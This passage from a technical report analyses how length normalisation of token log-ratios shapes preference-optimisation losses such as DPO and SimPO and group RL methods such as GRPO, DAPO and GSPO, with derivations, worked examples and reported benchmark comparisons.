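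If every token's log-ratio falls by the same amount, both averages fall equally and the margin stays the same. But averaging gives up a different cancellation. When two responses begin with the same sentence, the summed loss pushes each of its tokens up and down with equal weight. Under the averaged loss, a shared token has a net weight of

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\Big(\frac{1}{\lvert y_w\rvert}-\frac{1}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\Big).$$

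With 100 chosen tokens, 300 rejected tokens and $\beta=20$, the net weight on each token in a shared opening is +0.067 at the first step. This is more than the weight of 0.05 on any token in the summed loss at $\beta=0.1$. With the lengths swapped, the net weight is −0.067. The averaged loss therefore makes shared openings more likely when the chosen response is shorter and less likely when it is longer, although the opening gives no evidence of which response is better.

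### The average is not a log-probability

The exponential of the average log-likelihood is the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

$$\bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/\lvert y\rvert},$$

which, like the geometric mean over a group, is not a probability. If a model writes exactly ten tokens and chooses each from two equally likely options, the geometric means of the 1,024 possible responses add up to 512 instead of 1.

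The Bradley-Terry model can still use the average, since it needs only a score for each response. But the argument that connects DPO's loss to reward maximisation with a KL penalty no longer applies. Meng and colleagues motivate SimPO intuitively and say that it needs a more rigorous theoretical analysis.

A length-normalised reward does follow from an objective in which the penalty depends on length. The derivation that follows is this report's own. Suppose the KL term of each response is divided by its length:

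$$\max_\pi\;\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{\lvert y\rvert}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, and this constraint contributes a multiplier $c(x)$ that is the same for every response. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ to zero gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\frac{\Delta(y)}{\lvert y\rvert}+\frac{\beta}{\lvert y\rvert}+c(x).$$

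The first term is the length-normalised implicit reward, and $c(x)$ cancels between the two sides of a pair. The middle term remains because it varies with length. In ordinary DPO it would be $\beta$ for every response and would be absorbed into the constant. With $\beta=5$, a 100-token chosen response and a 300-token rejected one, the middle term adds 0.033 to the scaled margin, which raises the preference probability from 50 to 50.8 per cent.

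Length-normalised DPO leaves this term out, which is an advantage. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, of 100 and 300 tokens, with equal rewards and a reference probability of one half each. The optimum of the objective above gives the short response 29 per cent and the long one 71 per cent, whatever the value of $\beta$. Dividing by length makes the penalty on the short response count three times as much as the penalty on the long one, so moving probability to the long response makes the total penalty negative. A loss that included the leftover term would reproduce this shift. Length-normalised DPO instead requires equal average log-ratios when rewards are equal, and only the reference distribution satisfies this in the example.

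The leftover term disappears if the objective instead uses a penalty that cannot become negative:

$$\sum_y\frac{\beta}{\lvert y\rvert}\Big[\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\pi(y\mid x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big].$$

Each bracket is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Its derivative is the log-ratio alone, so the reward is exactly $\beta\Delta(y)/\lvert y\rvert+c(x)$. Length-normalised DPO therefore has a consistent objective, but its penalty is weaker for long responses, so their total likelihood can move further from the reference model's than that of short responses. At $\beta=5$, a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a difference of 20 between the summed log-ratios of two 100-token responses, and 200 for two 1,000-token responses. Ordinary DPO at $\beta=0.1$ gives 10 in both cases. Training usually stops well before the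 differences become this large.

### Ablations of SimPO and DPO

Meng and colleagues tested length normalisation by removing it from SimPO and adding it to DPO. Both tests used 7-billion-parameter Mistral models in two setups. In Mistral-Base, the starting model had been through only supervised fine-tuning, and the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback. In Mistral-Instruct, an already tuned model wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a separate scoring model picked the best and the worst.

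The first two score columns below come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, compares answers to 805 questions with its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical queries and does not correct for length.

| Loss | Setup | AlpacaEval 2, summed | AlpacaEval 2, averaged | Arena-Hard, summed | Arena-Hard, averaged |
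|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Mistral-Base | 11.9 | 21.5 | 9.4 | 16.6 |
| SimPO | Mistral-Instruct | 19.1 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| DPO | Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.0 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| DPO | Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 21.7 | 16.3 | 15.6 |

SimPO depends heavily on dividing by the number of tokens. Removing this step lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores by 9.6 and 13.0 points, while setting the target $\gamma$ to zero lowered them by 4.7 and 1.2. The paper reports that the model trained without length normalisation wrote long, repetitive text.

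Suppose every token has a log-probability of −0.5, $\beta=0.1$, and there is no target. If the two responses have 300 and 200 tokens, their log-likelihoods are −150 and −100. When the longer response is chosen, the summed margin starts at −50 and the sigmoid factor is 0.993. When the shorter response is chosen, the margin starts at +50 and the factor is 0.007. Pairs with a longer chosen response therefore have almost 150 times the weight of the others, and training consists largely of making long responses more likely.

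The measurements fit this account. After training without length normalisation, the chosen response had a lower average log-likelihood than the rejected one in pairs where the chosen response was shorter. On held-out data, the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-likelihood was 0.82 without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO also sums log-likelihoods over tokens, but subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood removes the initial advantage that short responses would otherwise have.

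This ablation is weakened by the paper's hyperparameter lists, which omit the version without length normalisation. If that version kept SimPO's $\beta$ of 2 or more, the scaled margins in the example would be −100 and +100, and a smaller coefficient might have done better. A related baseline, CPO, suggests that even a tuned version would not have matched SimPO. CPO uses summed log-likelihoods without a reference model and adds an NLL term. With $\beta$ tuned between 0.01 and 0.1, it scored 9.8 in Mistral-Base and 23.8 in Mistral-Instruct, far below SimPO in both.

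Averaging raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 5.9 points in Mistral-Base, almost to SimPO's level, but lowered it by 5.1 in Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues point out that the Mistral-Base data have a strong length bias, whereas chosen and rejected responses in Mistral-Instruct are similar in length. They also argue that the reference model already gives DPO a separate target margin for each pair.

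This explains why averaging did not help in Mistral-Instruct, but it does not explain the drop. If both responses in a pair have the same length $L$, the averaged loss is the summed loss with a coefficient of $\beta/L$. Averaging therefore still changes the balance between prompts with short and long answers, and it needs a new value of $\beta$. Either could have caused the drop. Chance could have too, since the paper gives only one score per method and setup.

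RRHF provides weaker evidence. Its closest counterpart among the paper's baselines, SLiC-HF, sums log-likelihoods instead of averaging them, but also adds a fixed margin. RRHF scored 0.7 to 4.4 points higher than SLiC-HF on AlpacaEval 2 in three of the four setups and slightly lower in the fourth.

### The account in "Normalized Rewards"

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, examine why DPO and SimPO tend to lower the likelihood of chosen and rejected responses together. They attribute this to the cancellation of $Z(x)$, which leaves nothing in the loss to keep the implicit rewards at the right level.

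The paper's illustration has three responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Training sees only that A is better than B. The likelihoods of A and B both fall while C's stays the same, so the total drops below 1 and C's share of it grows. A real language model cannot behave this way because, as the paper notes, its output probabilities always add up to 1. If A and B become less likely, other responses must become more likely. The underlying point still holds, because DPO's loss is the same for log-ratios of +1 and −1 as for log-ratios of −1 and −3, so it does not determine how much probability moves from A and B to other responses.

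The proposed remedy, N-DPO, combines length-normalised DPO with a penalty on changes in the pair's total:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

Im and colleagues use geometric means in the penalty because the probability of a whole response shrinks exponentially with length, which would make the penalty unstable. But the sum of two geometric means can stay constant while the pair's total probability changes. Suppose both responses have 100 tokens and a geometric mean of 0.5, and training moves the chosen one to 0.51 and the rejected one to 0.49. The penalty is still zero, although the pair's total probability has grown by a factor of 3.7. The penalty prevents both averages from falling together, which length-normalised DPO without the penalty neither rewards nor discourages.

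The paper's experiments use three models trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from the main experiment and from an ablation with $\lambda=0$, which is length-normalised DPO alone.

| Model | DPO, main | N-DPO, main | Length normalisation only, ablation | N-DPO, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.7 | 25.5 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 25.0 | 28.5 | 29.4 |
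| OLMo-7B-SFT | 9.0 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 8.0 |

N-DPO beat DPO on all three models. The relative gain on Llama was 15 per cent, although the paper's text gives it as more than 20. N-DPO also had a higher average across seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. On Llama, DPO lowered that average by 3.3 points, while N-DPO raised it by 3.0.

These results do not show whether length normalisation alone improves DPO. N-DPO's scores differ by up to 4.4 points between the two experiments, so comparing DPO in one with length-normalised DPO in the other would be unreliable. Within the ablation, the penalty added 0.7 to 1.9 points to length-normalised DPO. Adding it to SimPO, which already averages over tokens, changed the win rate by −0.3 points on Mistral, −1.2 on Llama and +3.6 on OLMo. On OLMo, the benchmark average also fell by 4.1 points.

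The paper also reports how the fall in likelihood is distributed over tokens. In Llama trained with DPO, most token log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. For Mistral, the lowest 5 per cent of tokens had a mean log-ratio of −4.1 and, by the paper's counts, accounted for about two thirds of the total fall. Few responses therefore resemble the examples where every token changes equally. A single token at −10 lowers the average by 0.05 in a 200-token response and by 0.01 in a 1,000-token one, so averaging obscures such a token more in long responses.

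According to Im and colleagues, the penalty reduces these extreme changes. Their plots for Llama show this, but in their Mistral results the changes were larger after N-DPO than after DPO. The mean log-ratio per token for Mistral was −0.48 after N-DPO and −0.30 after DPO, and the lowest 5 per cent averaged −6.0 after N-DPO and −4.1 after DPO. N-DPO's tuned learning rate was three times DPO's, which may account for the larger changes.

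### Long reasoning traces

Averaging matters most for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. With 30,000 tokens per side and $\beta=0.1$, summed DPO reaches a scaled margin of 2 when each token's log-ratio has moved by only 0.0003.

*Limite 1B*, an October 2026 report on a small model for mathematics, describes one epoch of length-normalised DPO after distillation from a larger model and before reinforcement learning. The loss comes from Ahrabian and colleagues, who call it LN-DPO. The preference data come from the Olmo 3 project. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated the chosen responses, and a 0.6-billion-parameter one generated the rejected responses. Training took 140 updates of 128 pairs each, with contexts of up to 65,536 tokens.

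After this stage, accuracy rose by 4.2 to 9.5 points on all seven mathematics benchmarks, measured with a context limit of 131,072 tokens. The report does not compare the averaged loss with the summed one, so the gain cannot be credited to the averaging. In its later reinforcement-learning stages, the same project gives every token in the batch equal weight instead of averaging within each response. It notes that both choices introduce biases that depend on length.

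The model's answers also became longer on every benchmark, by 19 to 59 per cent. On a set of research-level problems, the mean length rose from about 41,000 to 65,000 tokens. With the shorter context limit of 65,536 tokens, accuracy fell on four of the seven benchmarks, probably because the limit cut off many of the longer answers. Averaging makes the scores depend less on length, but it does not stop the trained model from writing longer answers.

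Peng and colleagues found the opposite when they applied SimPO's loss to their pairs of reasoning traces, in which the rejected response will often be longer. After training, four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters used 19 to 35 per cent fewer tokens on average, and their accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points. The paper compares the trained models with the original ones and with methods that intervene during generation, so its experiments do not isolate the effect of averaging either.

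A likely explanation is that output length depends mainly on which responses the data favour. A response ends when the model writes an end marker, which is a token like any other. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100. Summed DPO at $\beta=0.1$ starts by raising the probability of the chosen response's end marker and lowering that of the rejected one's, each with a weight of 0.05. With averaging at $\beta=20$, the weights are 0.033 and 0.1, so the push against stopping after 100 tokens is twice as strong. If the chosen responses are usually longer, this part of the gradient encourages longer outputs, and averaging can strengthen it. This is an inference from the formula, and training on all the other tokens also affects where a model stops.

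The generation lengths in the SimPO paper also show that an averaged loss does not always produce shorter text. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's answers were 13 to 26 per cent longer than DPO's in three of the four setups and 3 per cent shorter in the fourth. Removing length normalisation from SimPO made answers 26 per cent longer in Mistral-Base but 6 per cent shorter in Mistral-Instruct.

### Length penalties, token sampling and discounts

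R-DPO acts on the length of the outputs. It assumes that the model should maximise $r(x,y)-\alpha\lvert y\rvert$, a reward with a fixed price per token. Solving for $r$ as in DPO gives $\beta\Delta(y)+\alpha\lvert y\rvert$ plus a constant, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]+\alpha(\lvert y_w\rvert-\lvert y_l\rvert)\big).$$

The added term is positive when the chosen response is longer, so the loss attributes part of the preference to length and has a smaller gradient. At $\alpha=0.05$, the smallest value Meng and colleagues searched, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a sigmoid factor of 0.007. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the factor starts at 0.993, so the pair affects training much more strongly.

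In Meng and colleagues' experiments, R-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 1 to 10 per cent shorter than DPO's in all four setups. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 0.6 points lower to 2.3 points higher than DPO's. R-DPO's length penalty leaves the log-ratios as sums over tokens, so their scale still grows with length.

SamPO is the equal-length token sampling that Lu and colleagues tested. If $\ell$ is the length of the shorter response, the sampled score of the longer one is on average $\ell$ times its average log-ratio. The expected margin is therefore

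$$\ell\Big[\frac{\Delta(y_w)}{\lvert y_w\rvert}-\frac{\Delta(y_l)}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\Big],$$

which is the length-normalised margin multiplied by $\ell$. SamPO thus removes the effect of unequal lengths within a pair, apart from sampling noise. But a pair of 1,000-token responses still has five times the scale of a pair of 200-token ones.

LD-DPO keeps all tokens but discounts the excess. The longer response counts in full up to the length of the shorter one, and a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the log-ratios of its remaining tokens:

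$$\sum_{t\le\ell}\delta_t(y)+\alpha\sum_{t>\ell}\delta_t(y).$$

At $\alpha=1$, LD-DPO is ordinary DPO, and at $\alpha=0$ it truncates the longer response to the length of the shorter one. Like SamPO, it reduces the effect of length differences within a pair but not between prompts. It also gives less weight to the end of the longer response, so if a long solution goes wrong only in its last lines, the tokens that contain the mistake count for less.

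The next table compares all five losses on a 100-token chosen response and a 300-token rejected one. Length-normalised DPO uses $\beta=20$ and the others use $\beta=0.1$. R-DPO also uses $\alpha=0.05$, and LD-DPO uses $\alpha=0.5$. The last column shows the change in the scaled margin when every token's log-ratio falls by 0.01.

| Loss | First-step weight, chosen token | First-step weight, rejected token | Change in scaled margin |
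|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0 |
| R-DPO | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| SamPO (on average) | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0 |
| LD-DPO | 0.05 | 0.05, then 0.025 after token 100 | +0.1 |

If both responses were ten times as long, the change in the last column would be ten times as large for DPO, R-DPO and LD-DPO. Length-normalised DPO is the only one of the five whose margin does not grow with the length of the pair when the average log-ratios stay the same. R-DPO is the only one with an explicit length penalty. The penalty does not depend on how the log-ratios enter the loss, so a designer whose model produces responses that are too long could add it to a length-normalised margin, with a new value of $\alpha$.

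## Combining the two averages when lengths differ

Responses in one group rarely have the same length, so a group loss needs a rule for combining token log-ratios within and across responses. Four rules are common. The *token sum* adds up the token log-ratios in each response and averages these sums over the responses, as Wang and colleagues do in mDPO. The *per-response average* divides each sum by the response's length before averaging over the responses, as Leng and colleagues do. The *pooled average* adds up the token log-ratios of all responses in the group and divides by the total number of tokens. The *fixed divisor* divides each response's sum by the same constant $C$, such as the maximum length the training setup allows, and then averages over the responses.

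### A group with one short and one long response

Suppose a chosen group has one response of 50 tokens and one of 500, so $k=2$ and $N=550$ tokens in total. The table gives the weight of each token in the group score and the total weight of each response, with $C=1{,}000$.

| Rule | Group score | Token in short response | Token in long response | Short response, total | Long response, total | Share of long response |
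|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token sum | $\frac1k\sum_y\Delta(y)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 250 | 91% |
| Per-response average | $\frac1k\sum_y\frac{\Delta(y)}{\lvert y\rvert}$ | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Pooled average | $\frac1N\sum_y\Delta(y)$ | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 91% |
| Fixed divisor | $\frac{1}{kC}\sum_y\Delta(y)$ | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 91% |

The token sum, the pooled average and the fixed divisor give every token in the group the same weight, so the long response's share is its share of the tokens, 500 out of 550. The per-response average gives both responses an equal share, so each token in the short response counts ten times as much as a token in the long one.

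### Scale between groups and between the two sides

The three rules with a 91 per cent share agree on this group if $\beta$ is chosen separately for each. With $\beta=0.1$ for the token sum, 27.5 for the pooled average and 100 for the fixed divisor, all three give every token a gradient weight of 0.025 at the first step. The fixed divisor then agrees with the token sum on every other group too, because dividing by $C$ in a preference loss is equivalent to mDPO with a coefficient of $\beta/C$. The pooled average matches them only on groups with a mean length of 275 tokens.

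A second prompt has chosen responses ten times as long, at 500 and 5,000 tokens, and for both prompts the rejected responses match the chosen ones in length. If training has raised every chosen token's log-ratio to +0.005 and lowered every rejected one's to −0.005, the first prompt has a scaled margin of 0.275 and a sigmoid factor of 0.43 under all three rules. For the second prompt, the token sum and the fixed divisor give a scaled margin of 2.75 and a factor of 0.06. The pooled average keeps the factor at 0.43 and the group's total weight fixed, but each token has a tenth of the weight it would have in the first prompt. It also makes a response's weight depend on the lengths of the other responses in its group. A 50-token response has half the group's weight when grouped with another 50-token response, but 9 per cent when grouped with a 500-token one.

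The chosen and rejected sides of a comparison can also differ in scale. Suppose the chosen group has responses of 50 and 500 tokens, as before, and the rejected group has two responses of 100 tokens each. The next table uses the coefficients above, and 27.5 for the per-response average. Its second column shows the net weight, at the first step, on a token that opens all four responses. The third column shows how the scaled margin changes when every token's log-ratio falls by 0.01.

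| Rule | Net weight on a shared opening token | Change in scaled margin |
|---|---|---|
| Token sum | 0 | −0.175 |
| Per-response average | +0.014 | 0 |
| Pooled average | −0.088 | 0 |
| Fixed divisor | 0 | −0.175 |

The pooled average divides by 550 on the chosen side and by 200 on the rejected side, so it pushes the shared opening down with more than three times the weight of an ordinary chosen token. The token sum and the fixed divisor do not push the opening up or down, but their margin changes when all log-ratios fall together.

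When the two responses in a pair differ in length, no rule that gives all tokens in a response the same weight can avoid both errors. A shared opening cancels only if the token weights on the two sides are equal, and a general fall cancels only if the total weights are equal. Larger groups can sometimes meet both conditions. In this example, token weights of 0.89 for the short chosen response, 0.11 for the long one and 0.5 for each rejected one would do so, but the lengths of the chosen responses would then determine how much each one counts.

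### GRPO and the objection to per-response averaging

The same choice arises in reinforcement learning on groups of sampled responses, where experiments have studied it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples $G$ responses to a prompt and gives every token in response $i$ the same advantage $A_i$, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO averages the token terms within each response and then across responses, so a token's weight at the first update is $A_i/(G\lvert y_i\rvert)$.

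Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that this average distorts how long the model's answers become. It reinforces each token more strongly in short correct answers than in long ones, and penalises each token less in long incorrect answers than in short ones. If a 50-token and a 500-token answer are both wrong and both have an advantage of −1, each token in the long answer is penalised a tenth as much as each token in the short one.

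The size of the incentive follows from a standard identity. If the advantage of each response is treated as a fixed number,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{A(y)}{\lvert y\rvert}\Big]=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{A(y)}{\lvert y\rvert}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The right-hand side is GRPO's gradient at the first update after sampling. GRPO therefore trains the model as if the reward were the advantage divided by response length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 0.02 at 50 tokens but only 0.002 at 500, so a model that cannot solve a problem can reduce its penalty by writing a longer wrong answer.

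The proposed replacement, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response's length. Any constant gives the same objective up to scale, and Liu and colleagues suggest the maximum number of generated tokens. They also stop dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. They checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm whose formula sums over tokens, and found that all five divided by response length. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every context has the same length.

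In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH competition problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this, and its incorrect answers on five benchmarks were substantially shorter. The results are shown as curves, without figures for the gap. Because Liu and colleagues changed the length division and the standard deviation together, the two effects cannot be separated from the curves, although only the length division acts directly on length. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 competition problems (43.3 per cent).

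*RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes much of the growth in length to incorrect responses, as the identity would suggest. In its experiments, a fine-tuning method that learned from both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than one that learned only from correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) examines how much correct and incorrect samples each contribute to training. Repeating its runs with Dr. GRPO's correction gave the same performance trends, so the length bias did not explain its results.

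### DAPO's pooled tokens

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also addresses the low weight that per-response averaging gives each token in a long response. This weighting limits what the model can learn from the reasoning in good long responses, and it makes the per-token penalty too small to prevent bad ones, which often contain gibberish or repetition. DAPO instead adds up the token terms of all $G$ responses to a prompt and divides by their total number of tokens.

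The paper reports scores from adding its techniques one at a time when training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + a higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + a gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41 |
| + pooled tokens | 42 |
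| + discarding prompts with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

Pooling contributed one of the 20 points. The paper acknowledges that this gain is small and justifies pooling mainly by steadier training and healthier growth in response length. Two of the other changes had already dealt with overlong responses before pooling was added, so pooling might have contributed more if it had come first.

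A pooled average also depends on which tokens are pooled. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical reasoning model, uses DAPO's rule but computes the average separately for each local batch. It reports that results vary slightly with local batch size. If one local batch has 550 tokens and another has 5,500, and both count equally in the update, each token in the smaller batch has ten times the weight of a token in the larger one.

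### GSPO and GMPO average the importance ratio

Two later methods average over tokens for a different purpose. Reinforcement learning often takes several gradient steps on one large batch of sampled responses, so after the first step the current model differs from the one that generated them. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's term by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. GRPO also clips the ratio, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved too far in the intended direction.

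Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that a ratio based on a single token adds noise instead of correcting anything, and that the noise builds up in long responses. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response:

$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lvert y\rvert}.$$

Without the exponent, a rise of 0.001 in every token's log-probability would give a ratio of 1.05 for 50 tokens, 1.65 for 500 and 148 for 5,000, and each length would need its own clipping range. With it, the ratio is 1.001 in all three cases. GSPO's clipping limits are correspondingly narrow, allowing the ratio to rise by 0.0004 or fall by 0.0003, compared with 0.27 and 0.2 for the GRPO baseline. The upper limit allows the likelihood of a 50-token response to rise by 2 per cent, that of a 500-token response by 22 per cent, and that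 of a 10,000-token response by a factor of 55. Length-normalised DPO similarly lets the total likelihood of long responses move further from the reference model.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the full ratio corrects exactly for the change of model but has high variance, and that the length-normalising exponent reduces the variance but introduces bias.

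The objection that Liu and colleagues raised still applies to GSPO. Differentiating $s(y)$ produces a factor of $1/\lvert y\rvert$, so each token again has weight $A_i/(G\lvert y_i\rvert)$, now multiplied by a ratio that all tokens in the response share. Zheng and colleagues report curves in which GSPO reaches higher training reward and benchmark scores than GRPO for the same computation, in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that activates only some of its parameters for each token. Both methods divide by response length, so the gap reflects the ratio and the clipping and is not evidence about how to weight short and long responses.

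Another experiment suggests that GSPO's ratio matters mainly for clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model of the same type with a close variant of GSPO, once with the ratio as a weight and once without. Both versions clipped whole responses, and their learning curves mostly overlapped.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (GMPO), also use the geometric mean of the token ratios, but clip each token's ratio before averaging. Suppose nine tokens have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 10. GRPO gives the last token ten times the weight of each of the others, while GMPO gives all ten the same weight, 1.26, which is the geometric mean of their ratios. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) treats GRPO's arithmetic mean and GMPO's geometric mean as two fixed members of a wider family of averages and proposes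 a method that generalises the choice of average.

The GMPO paper provides one of the few side-by-side comparisons with numbers. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | GMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.5 | 42.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.2 | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.3 | 61.5 | 63.4 |

GMPO leads in all three rows, but like GSPO it keeps GRPO's division by length, and it also uses a wider clipping range. Comparing GRPO with Dr. GRPO comes closer to testing the averaging rule. Dr. GRPO's scores differ from GRPO's by −0.4, +0.2 and +2.2 points.

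Zhao and colleagues also removed the factor $1/\lvert y\rvert$ from GMPO's exponent, which lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 52.7 to 52.0. They conclude that the normalisation is crucial. The evidence for this is weak, because each model gave one answer per question and AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one question moves the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. The version without the factor scored 6.7 points lower on AIME but 6.0 points higher on AMC, another competition. Removing the factor also turns the geometric mean back into a plain product of ratios, so this ablation changes more than the weighting of short and long responses.

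### Comparisons from 2026

*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three of these methods as baselines for its own. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 47.2 for GRPO, 48.4 for GSPO and 51.7 for DAPO. DAPO led GRPO by 4.5 points, but it also changes clipping and prompt selection. In DAPO's own ablation, those two changes together added ten points and pooling added one.

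Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) used a cleaner setup in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO's per-response average and with DAPO's pooled average, keeping the rest of the configuration the same. They also trained versions with explicit length penalties. All updates used freshly sampled responses, so the importance ratios were 1 and only the weighting of tokens could differ between the two averages. In the main text, they don't single out either average as better. Their main finding is that accuracy tends to rise with answer length up to a point and then levels off or falls.

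For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the pooled average without a penalty gave 19.5 per cent accuracy on AIME 2024, with answers of more than 12,000 tokens. With the best penalty, accuracy was 24.7 per cent at about 6,600 tokens. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, the version without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalised one. An averaging rule that lengthens answers can therefore raise accuracy in one setup and lower it in another, so small differences between rules are hard to interpret unless a paper also reports output lengths.

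Together, these experiments provide stronger support for the claim that per-response averaging encourages long incorrect answers than for any claim about accuracy. The accuracy differences attributable to the averaging rule are mostly around a point, and their sign varies.

### What carries over to preference losses

When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the weights in reinforcement learning can be converted directly into weights for a group preference loss. With $k_w$ correct and $k_l$ incorrect answers, GRPO's advantages are $\sqrt{k_l/k_w}$ for correct answers and $-\sqrt{k_w/k_l}$ for incorrect ones. The next table gives the weight of a token in a correct answer at the first update, where $N_x$ is the number of tokens in all answers to the prompt.

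| Method | Weight of a correct token | Matching rule in a preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, GSPO, GMPO | $\dfrac{\sqrt{k_wk_l}}{G}\cdot\dfrac{1}{k_w\lvert y\rvert}$ | Per-response average |
| Dr. GRPO | $\dfrac{k_wk_l}{G^2C}\cdot\dfrac{1}{k_w}$ | Token sum or fixed divisor |
| DAPO | $\dfrac{\sqrt{k_wk_l}}{N_x}\cdot\dfrac{1}{k_w}$ | Token sum, rescaled for each prompt |

The first factor in each weight is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the second follows the matching rule. The weights for incorrect tokens have the opposite sign and use $k_l$ instead of $k_w$ in the second factor. DAPO pools correct and incorrect answers together, so within a prompt its weights have the same proportions as mDPO's. None of these methods corresponds to a preference loss that pools chosen and rejected tokens separately, so their results are not evidence for such a loss.

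The incentive to write long incorrect answers should carry over most closely to online preference training, where the model learns from its own fresh answers and the identity above applies. Leng and colleagues train this way, with per-response averages and $\beta=5$, so the sigmoid factor falls to 0.12 only when the average token log-ratios of the two sides differ by 0.4. While the difference stays well below 0.4, the factor remains near one half and the loss weights tokens much as GRPO does. With a fixed dataset from other models, how often a response appears in training does not depend on the trained model's probabilities, and the identity does not predict which lengths the model will come to favour.

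The stability arguments for GSPO and GMPO do not apply to preference losses. They concern token weights that contain the token's own importance ratio, and a preference loss has no such ratio. Its score is already a sum or average of logarithms, and all tokens in a response share one weight. The log-ratio in a preference loss also accumulates from the reference model onwards and can become much larger, whereas an importance ratio returns to 1 whenever the model samples a new batch.

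Dr. GRPO's remedy, dividing by a constant $C$, also has a different effect in a preference loss. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), whose later versions cover these methods, writes the gradient weight of a token in Dr. GRPO as the importance ratio times the advantage, or zero if clipping applies. The advantage comes from the rewards and does not depend on how the loss averages over tokens, so changing $C$ rescales every gradient equally. In a preference loss, the advantage is replaced by a sigmoid factor whose argument is the averaged score itself. Doubling $C$ at a fixed $\beta$ therefore halves the scaled margin, which delays saturation in addition to rescaling the gradient.

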